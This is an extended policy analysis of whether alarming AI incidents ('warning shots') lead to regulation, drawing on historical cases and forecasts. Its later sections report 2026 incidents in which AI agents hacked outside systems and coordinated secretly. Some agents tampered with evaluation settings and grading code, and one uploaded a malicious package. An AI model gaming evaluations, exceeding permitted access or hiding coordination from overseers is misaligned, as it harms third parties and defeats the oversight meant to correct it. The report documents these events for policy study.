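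A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* traces the term to Kingdon's approach. Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the subjects of his *After Disaster*, and concluded that such events do not automatically open policy windows. Signé writes that the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to press for change.

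Earthquakes and hurricanes show why organized groups matter. American seismologists and engineers had formed a strong lobby for safer buildings, so after an earthquake Congress heard a good deal about preventing the next disaster. There was no comparable lobby for hurricanes, and the discussion after them was mostly about relief.

An alarming event may win a proposal serious attention without producing a law. Herweg and colleagues, whose work Signé summarizes, call the period of attention the "agenda window" and separate it from the "decision window", in which politicians adopt the proposal or don't. Vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter mainly in the decision window. At that stage, SB 1047 failed and New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

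Signé also reports that Schiff (2024) compared social media with the agenda of the US Congress and found that public discussion of AI drew policymakers' attention only when it was about economic effects, not ethics. If the same pattern holds for safety, a wave of layoffs might get a faster response from Congress than evidence that a model had escaped control. But the study measured attention, which is only level 1 on the scale of policy effect.

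### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Nate Soares thinks governments have already responded badly to an alarming event that was easier to handle than one involving AI would be. His evidence, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022), is the response to COVID-19, especially the continuation of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

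Biosecurity experts had worried for years that such work could start a pandemic through a laboratory accident. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 began that way. Soares thought the possibility should have been enough to prompt a ban, after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. A ban also seemed to require little sacrifice, since few researchers do this work, governments fund much of it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet by 2022, he wrote, people trying to improve biosecurity policy had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected governments to do worse on AI, which has an enormous industry behind it and a more abstract argument against it.

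He had some sympathy with the objection that the reformers had simply been too junior, and that their advice would count for more in twenty years. But he said that anyone who relied on it had to explain why sensible advice would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

In the best short reply to Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo commented that governments are large and erratic, and can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. COVID-19 was only one case, so he still saw some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sensibly about AI. He admitted that examples would make his reply more convincing, and asked for some.

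Other commenters suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One of them, Kaj Sotala, recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Modern armies had little use for chemical weapons, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. Nuclear weapons support Kokotajlo's argument better, because many governments had strong reasons to want them and few have built them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and could put pressure on smaller allies. Advanced AI could also be very profitable, unlike nuclear weapons, which cost money to keep.

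Two AI safety researchers thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind, and neither was counting on a warning shot to produce a new law. Evan Hubinger had always hoped that one would change the behaviour of AI companies already sensitive to the risk. Rohin Shah expected it to bring more work on alignment and to make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques.

This is plausible, and a company can act faster than Congress. But competition limits its response, since in Tan's race model, learning that the disaster would be worse gives a developer no reason to let its rival go first. A warning shot could persuade a company to spend more on safety without persuading it to stop racing.

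### What happened to gain-of-function research

Soares's main example has changed a good deal since he wrote. On 20 July 2026 the American government issued a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Federal agencies may not fund work that is intended to produce one of these outcomes, or that runs a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review work that might produce such an outcome before an agency can fund it. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy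 the first explicit prohibition of this research.

The ban has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded work, and a footnote in the policy says that stopping all of it would require new legislation. The policy can only encourage other countries to follow. It also exempts most purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents.

Microbiologists dislike it for the opposite reason. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*). Even some scientists who wanted stricter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

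The route to the ban began in the summer of 2014, when American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of flu, though nobody died. That October the Obama administration paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review, described in ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*.

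A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service. He also suspended federal funding for the riskiest work in the meantime. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its own deadline for the new rules. The White House issued them in July 2026.

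A few embarrassing accidents in 2014 led to a pause within months, but a pandemic that killed millions took more than six years to lead to a stricter one. The most likely reason is that everyone agreed on what had happened in 2014, while the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed and the dispute quickly became partisan.

Kingdon's theory fits the later history well. The problem was familiar, and the proposals had been around since 2014. The politics changed in January 2025, when an administration took office whose supporters widely blamed a laboratory for the pandemic. GAO, the congressional watchdog, notes that Congress had bills that year to restrict this research or have it independently reviewed. But the ban came from the executive branch, so a later president could cancel it, as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI.

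Soares was therefore too pessimistic about whether the American government would ever act, but he was right that the response would be slow and that no global ban would follow. The slowness may matter most for AI, because if Christiano is right to give even odds of a takeover within three years, a good policy that arrives after six has at least an even chance of coming too late.

### Two forecasts

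Two of the people who replied to Soares put numbers on their hopes. Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would make the difference between "doom" and a flourishing future, given that the world was otherwise heading for doom. He broke this into four steps:

- At least one warning shot happens: 75%.
- People concerned about AI have a good plan for responding to it: 50%.
- They have enough influence to get the plan carried out: 35%.
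- The plan changes the outcome: 5%.

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded, so he could multiply them:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Lifland thought this was fairly high for a single way of reducing the danger.

Thomas Larsen used three steps. He put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one happened, he gave about an 80% chance that civilization would devote more resources to alignment and develop AI more cautiously. He then gave about a 70% chance that this shift would be enough to produce a safe AGI in time. At most, then:

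0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056, or 5.6%

Larsen's upper bound is between eight and nine times Lifland's figure, even though Lifland thought a warning shot was far more likely than Larsen did. The table compares their steps, with Lifland's plan and influence steps combined into one.

| Step | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | 75% | Under 10% |
| People respond well | 17.5% | 80% |
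| The response is enough | 5% | 70% |
| All three | 0.66% | Under 5.6% |
| The last two, if a warning shot has already happened | 0.875% | 56% |

Larsen and Lifland differ most on whether a good response would be enough, which Larsen puts at 70% and Lifland at 5%. Lifland's total would have been about 9.2%, higher than Larsen's, if he had used 70%, and Larsen's would have been at most 0.4% if he had used 5%.

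Part of that gap comes from how they framed the question. Lifland looked only at worlds that would otherwise end in doom, while Larsen asked how often things would go well after a large shift towards safety, which includes worlds that would have been fine anyway. If, hypothetically, 40 out of 100 worlds would be fine without the shift and 70 with it, the shift rescues 30 of the 60 doomed worlds, or 50%. That is still ten times Lifland's 5%, so most of the disagreement is real. Lifland thinks the danger is very hard to reduce even when people try. Larsen was more hopeful about the technical problem, though he warned that his 70% could easily change.

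Larsen and Soares were also thinking about different people's responses. Larsen largely agreed with Soares about governments, but he based his 80% estimate on AI researchers, whom he thought more important and easier to persuade. He expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment after a warning shot. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were writing, offered to bet against this. He also disputed Larsen's belief that OpenAI already had about thirty people working on alignment.

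Both men wrote quickly and called their numbers rough, so the numbers are more useful for showing where the two men disagree than for predicting anything. If the Hugging Face break-in counts as a warning shot, the first step has already happened, and the two forecasts move further apart, to less than 1% and 56%.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

A 2026 post on LessWrong tried to work out which kinds of event would lead governments to restrain AI. It argued that a warning shot has to meet eight conditions:

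- Likely: the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, so that people don't get used to it.
- Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
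- Followed by backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.
- Met by a ready response: well-placed advocates have a suitable policy prepared, and easier measures have already failed.

The post then applied the first seven conditions to several possible events. It omitted the last, whether a response is ready, because that depends more on advocates than on the event.

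A pandemic caused with the help of AI would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It might not be timely, because it could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much. Attributing it to AI would be even harder. Scientists have still not settled where the 1918 flu began, and even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, they might find no sign that a chatbot had helped. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, since companies would offer AI as a way to design vaccines and detect the next outbreak.

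The post argued that military uses of AI were not much more likely to change policy. AI already helps the American military choose targets, but the public sees little of this, and it has spread gradually. Robots that hunt people would viscerally alarm anyone, but Ukraine has been using armed drones and ground robots for years, and the public might blame the manufacturer or the police department that bought a robot before blaming the companies that train AI models. An army that watched one AI-programmed drone defeat ten ordinary ones would probably want more AI-programmed drones. Armies also have a strong reason to buy robots, since Ukraine's generals credit them with cutting casualties by up to 30%.

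The post rated cyberattacks on power, water or fuel supplies higher. They are likely, their effects can be visceral, and investigators can sometimes recognize an AI agent by its speed. But they may not be sudden or unexpected, because people have read about hacking for decades and each attack may be only slightly worse than the last. The post expected any backlash to turn into demand for AI that defends computers. Anthropic has already argued that the abilities criminals misuse are also crucial for defence.

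The post concluded that a warning shot may never lead to an adequate response, and that governments should act now. Its verdicts are sensible, but its standard of success is high. The standard is an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so a law requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would hardly count. This corresponds to level 5 on the five-level scale, and an event that fails the post's test could still lead to level 4.

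Backlash is the condition that sets AI apart from most other dangers, because an AI disaster, unlike an oil spill, could lead people to propose more of the same technology as the remedy. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not give its opponents a second chance, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, companies could say that bad people had always been the danger. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could say that a smarter model would have detected the trick.

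They also doubt that there will be a clear moment of alarm, because the damage an AI does won't grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence. People once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models did so in laboratory tests, the public was mostly unconcerned, because the tests were artificial and the attempts were clumsy. Later attempts are gradually becoming more competent, but each one is also less newsworthy than the last.

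*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. Such preparation makes surprise less likely, since people who have heard for years that AI will escape control won't be astonished when it does. But the same people mostly don't need to be both prepared and surprised. In Birkland's successful cases, a disaster surprised the public, and a smaller group of specialists knew what to ask for.

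### How five past alarms turned out

Few historical events meet all eight conditions, including some that led to strong rules.

Thalidomide was a sedative, sold from 1957, that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The Washington Post reported her story in July 1962. At the time, a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had developed from hearings on high prices was struggling in Congress. The scandal got the bill passed, and it became law less than three months later. It required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it, although the problem with thalidomide had been its safety.

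On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on anyone's health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to license reactors, so it could pause new licences for months and tighten rules on training and emergency planning without waiting for Congress. Regulators approved no new reactor construction from then until 2012. The accident was not the only cause, since orders for reactors had already been collapsing for several years because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

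The ozone hole had no visible victims. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them. In March 1985 governments signed a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer, which gave them a forum for further negotiations. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. It helped that DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes.

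In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol and some filling stations ran dry. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. Congress passed a wider reporting law in 2022. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, but the outage lasted only hours and drew little attention outside the security field.

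| Event | Harm | Did officials agree on the cause? | What was ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About 10,000 children with birth defects | Yes | Kefauver's bill | US drug law in 1962 |
| Three Mile Island | No proven deaths | Yes | A regulator with power over licences | Stricter rules, no ban |
| Ozone hole | None visible | Mostly | A general treaty, with substitutes in prospect | Global limits in 1987 |
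| Colonial Pipeline | Fuel shortages | Yes | An agency with emergency powers | Compulsory reporting within weeks |
| COVID-19, as a warning about risky laboratory work | At least 15 million deaths | No | The 2014 pause and 2017 reviews | US funding ban after six years |

The number of deaths doesn't predict the strength of the response. COVID-19 killed by far the most people and produced the slowest change in the rules on laboratory work, while the ozone hole led to a global treaty. Surprise doesn't seem essential, because scientists had already been warning about CFCs for eleven years, though few had expected such a large hole.

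In every case, officials already had a bill, a treaty or an agency with the power to act. That alone wasn't enough after COVID-19. Governments had the 2014 pause as a model but failed to use it for years because they didn't agree on what had caused the pandemic. Cost also mattered, since banning CFCs was less costly when they could be replaced. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because restricting a small field of virology would have cost even less.

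These five cases suggest that campaigners can affect whether an alarming event changes policy by having a response ready beforehand. They can't prove a rule, because they were chosen for their contrasts and it is easier to see that a response was ready once somebody has used it. For AI, the bans that California's governor vetoed and New York's governor removed are already written, and a legislature could take them up again in a week. Substitutes are harder to prepare, because no company has a harmless product that would replace frontier AI and earn as much.

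An alarming event can also help officials carry out a bad plan they already had. Soares and Yudkowsky recall that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. By the same logic, officials who already wanted a military AI programme or wider surveillance could use the disaster to justify it.

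### Whether anyone needs to die

Some advocates think strong rules will have to wait for an incident. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and compulsory oversight may become possible to discuss only after one, because governments find it hard to justify acting against an abstract danger. After an incident, they are being asked to respond to something that has already happened.

*Warning shots a theory*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, disagrees. It argues that hoping for a disaster is grim and that people are comparing AI with the wrong things. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a bad drug because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI failure could kill them too. Once they understand this, according to the essay, they will treat AI as they would a possible war. Its best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before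 anyone had detonated one.

The atomic bomb is a good example, but it doesn't support the essay's conclusion. Governments that understood the bomb early tried to build it before their enemies did. The essay notes that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. They built tens of thousands of warheads while they continued to disagree.

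A reader of the essay suggested, as a compromise, that a warning has to be visceral but not necessarily real, so a film or a detailed scenario might have the same effect as a disaster. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles, though by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who also wanted a treaty.

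## What did governments do after the incidents and warnings of July to November 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, but OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". By early December the US government had responded with a voluntary agreement, a task force and several bills, none of which had passed.

### The break-ins

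OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and thought it had isolated them from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents broke into another company's computers, seemingly mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test rather than to steal the answers. This was misaligned behavior in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI did not intend them to pursue a high score that way, though it is far from trying to seize power.

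A second incident, on 19 July, was arguably more worrying. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, interfering with the equipment OpenAI was using to check them.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real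 and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Within about ten weeks, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered other people's systems without permission.

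### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two colleagues who stayed at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him. Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Critics attacked Coxon's motives within days, and some stressed how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. Stauffer put his stay at six weeks, while *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) put it at four months. He had already learned a good deal about the industry in his years at OpenAI, so the short stay matters more for judging what he gave up. He forfeited his Anthropic equity, but he can't have earned much of it in that time, so he may have given up less than it sounds.

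Some politicians doubted his judgement instead. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still wanted a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to spend time learning about it.

### Many bills and no vote

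Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action in the three days after Coxon's post. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee. Others promoted bills they had already written. The table lists the main proposals circulating by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes most of them.

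| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and stop states from regulating AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
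| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Not yet public; it built on an earlier bill about innovation and accountability |

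Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was also preparing a kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The idea is popular because it is easy to explain, but it would have done little about the July break-in. OpenAI could presumably have switched its agents off at any time, but it was hard to notice what 700 of them were doing.

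The Thune–Klobuchar bill looked the most likely to pass, since Thune was the Senate majority leader. On 10 September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 15 September, Thune said only that they would see whether his bill got "any traction". Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The next day, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone.

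Lack of time made it harder for the House to act. On 11 September it had only four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson, a Republican, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but no broader effort.

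The senators also disagreed about substance. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak national standard. Republicans wanted the industry closely involved in writing any standard. By 29 September the talks had stalled. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

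### The case for leaving it to the companies

President Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and compared it to his two impeachments. The same day, he repeated the point in a phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a summit (Compton, 2026, *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*). In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

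*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) includes Trump's "hoax" post, which asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took such calls as a sign that something was wrong. But the marketing charge does not fit well when a company asks for rules that would ruin it, and the company's warning is easier to believe than one that would not hurt its business.

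Johnson thought the fears were overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that they should slow down if they wanted to, but that the government could not impose a moratorium because the United States would then lose its lead over China.

This argument has a serious weakness. Johnson thinks the United States can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, but he expects a single company to slow down alone even though its competitors would overtake it. If he is right about China, it is hard to see why a company would accept his offer. The companies could agree to slow down together, but by 18 September some of them were already facing a lawsuit over that idea.

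Two weeks later Johnson went further and called the fears a Chinese psychological operation, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the September warnings, which came mostly from people working for American AI companies.

Some Republicans disagreed with them. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, disputed the word "hoax". He still thought companies should regulate themselves first, but he wanted consequences for those that broke the rules and said Congress could make some of the rules law.

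### The White House lunch and the accord

On 29 September Trump and Johnson hosted a lunch at the White House for technology leaders, with 31 people on the guest list. Dario Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, instead of Sam Altman (Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). Afterwards Trump still opposed new safety rules and told reporters that the executives believed in "tremendous self-regulation".

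He and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
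- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is a level 3 measure, a voluntary commitment. It is more specific than the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, and its provisions for an outside auditor and for controls to prevent dangerous behaviour resemble duties that California's SB 1047 would have imposed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

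Participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Nextgov, which published that article, had just reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an education website.

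Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, but the federal term now also covers ordinary software such as spam filters, so anyone drafting a ban will have to define it carefully.

#### The task force

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days (until about 12 February 2027) to decide how the government should handle AI.

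The Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the force's vice-chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

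The export directive against Anthropic in June showed that this threat is credible. But a company can't easily predict what the force would punish, because there is no written standard.

On 3 December the six signatories agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

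### What the companies changed themselves

OpenAI made the clearest changes. Besides delaying Astra and tightening its safety requirements, it postponed its initial public offering. In late September Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The postponement counts against critics' claim that the warnings were meant to help sell shares. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

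Anthropic committed to the outside evaluation that Amodei had proposed. Meta signed the accord, though Zuckerberg rejected calls for a collective slowdown and said each company had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace.

Hubinger and Rohin Shah hoped in 2022 that a warning shot would change companies more than governments, and so far they look partly right. The companies added checks and delayed some releases, but kept racing. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

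### The midterms and California's lawsuit

In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but many Democrats had promised to take it up if they won. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had said in September that AI "should be one of our top priorities in the next Congress".

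Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. If investors sold because they expected stricter AI laws, they did not think those laws would have the effect that the theory of regulatory capture predicts, which is to protect the largest companies from competition. But they may have been more worried about limits on data centres.

Democrats will still need Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

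On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The most damaging evidence that it was foreseeable may come from inside OpenAI, where executives brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a September report in The New York Times.

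The lawsuit creates no new rule, so the scale of policy effect does not cover it. It could still matter a good deal, because a large award against OpenAI would be the kind of penalty that makes racing less attractive in Tan's model. But if California loses, other developers may conclude that an escape that injures nobody carries little legal risk.

The July break-in would probably not have counted as a loss of control that developers must report under SB 53, California's AI safety law, because nobody was hurt. The state is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond California.

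### Stronger bills in December

In early December, members of Congress published the strongest federal AI bills so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

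Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original version, had not formally joined the new one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations to test the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because the models that most alarmed employees in November were unreleased. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

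The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think the institute could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Sanders's proposed ban would go further, stopping development altogether rather than limiting its speed.

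The main problem with the SAFE draft is timing. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. That delay is half the period in Christiano's three-year forecast, and Congress would first have to pass the bill.

All three bills would reach level 5 if they became law. In early December they were still formal proposals (level 2), and Congress had enacted none of the bills described here.

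Hashim and colleagues also say that Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If companies won't release a model until officials are content, the government has a practical veto, which would be strange under a president who opposes regulation. But an informal veto has no published standard and depends on the wishes of whoever is in office. The administration's voluntary review scheme and its order against Anthropic both date from June, so the July incidents can't have caused them.

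### Outside the United States

The European Union didn't need a new law because its AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Legislators had agreed on all this years earlier, so none of it counts as a response to the break-ins.

Britain mainly supplied evidence, through the tests in which its AI Security Institute recorded models taking unsanctioned actions.

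In his "hoax" post, Trump said President Xi Jinping had announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. China already regulates public AI services, so that claim is hard to take literally. Xi came to Washington for a state dinner on 24 September, and the White House claimed progress on AI afterwards. That same week at the United Nations, Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation, while Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

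### How Hugging Face scores as a warning shot

The break-in clearly met three of the eight conditions in the 2026 LessWrong post on warning shots.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened, and other companies had similar incidents within weeks |
| Timely | Yes | The agents did limited damage, and people could still change how companies build and test AI |
| Visceral | No | Nobody was hurt, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face |
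| Sudden | Partly | The attack was quick, but news of the various incidents came out over more than two months |
| Unexpected | Partly | Hundreds of agents joining forces was new, but the public had known since April that AI was good at hacking |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI admitted it and METR confirmed it |
| Followed by backlash | Partly | It strengthened calls for regulation and led to a lawsuit, but the president promised not to "stifle" AI |
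| Met by a ready response | Partly | Several bills existed, but none had enough support, and an easier measure was still available |

The final condition also requires that easier measures have already failed, and in September they had not. Trump could offer a voluntary accord to anyone who wanted action, and six companies were willing to sign it. Politicians who want a law will have a stronger case if another serious incident happens after the auditors have started work.

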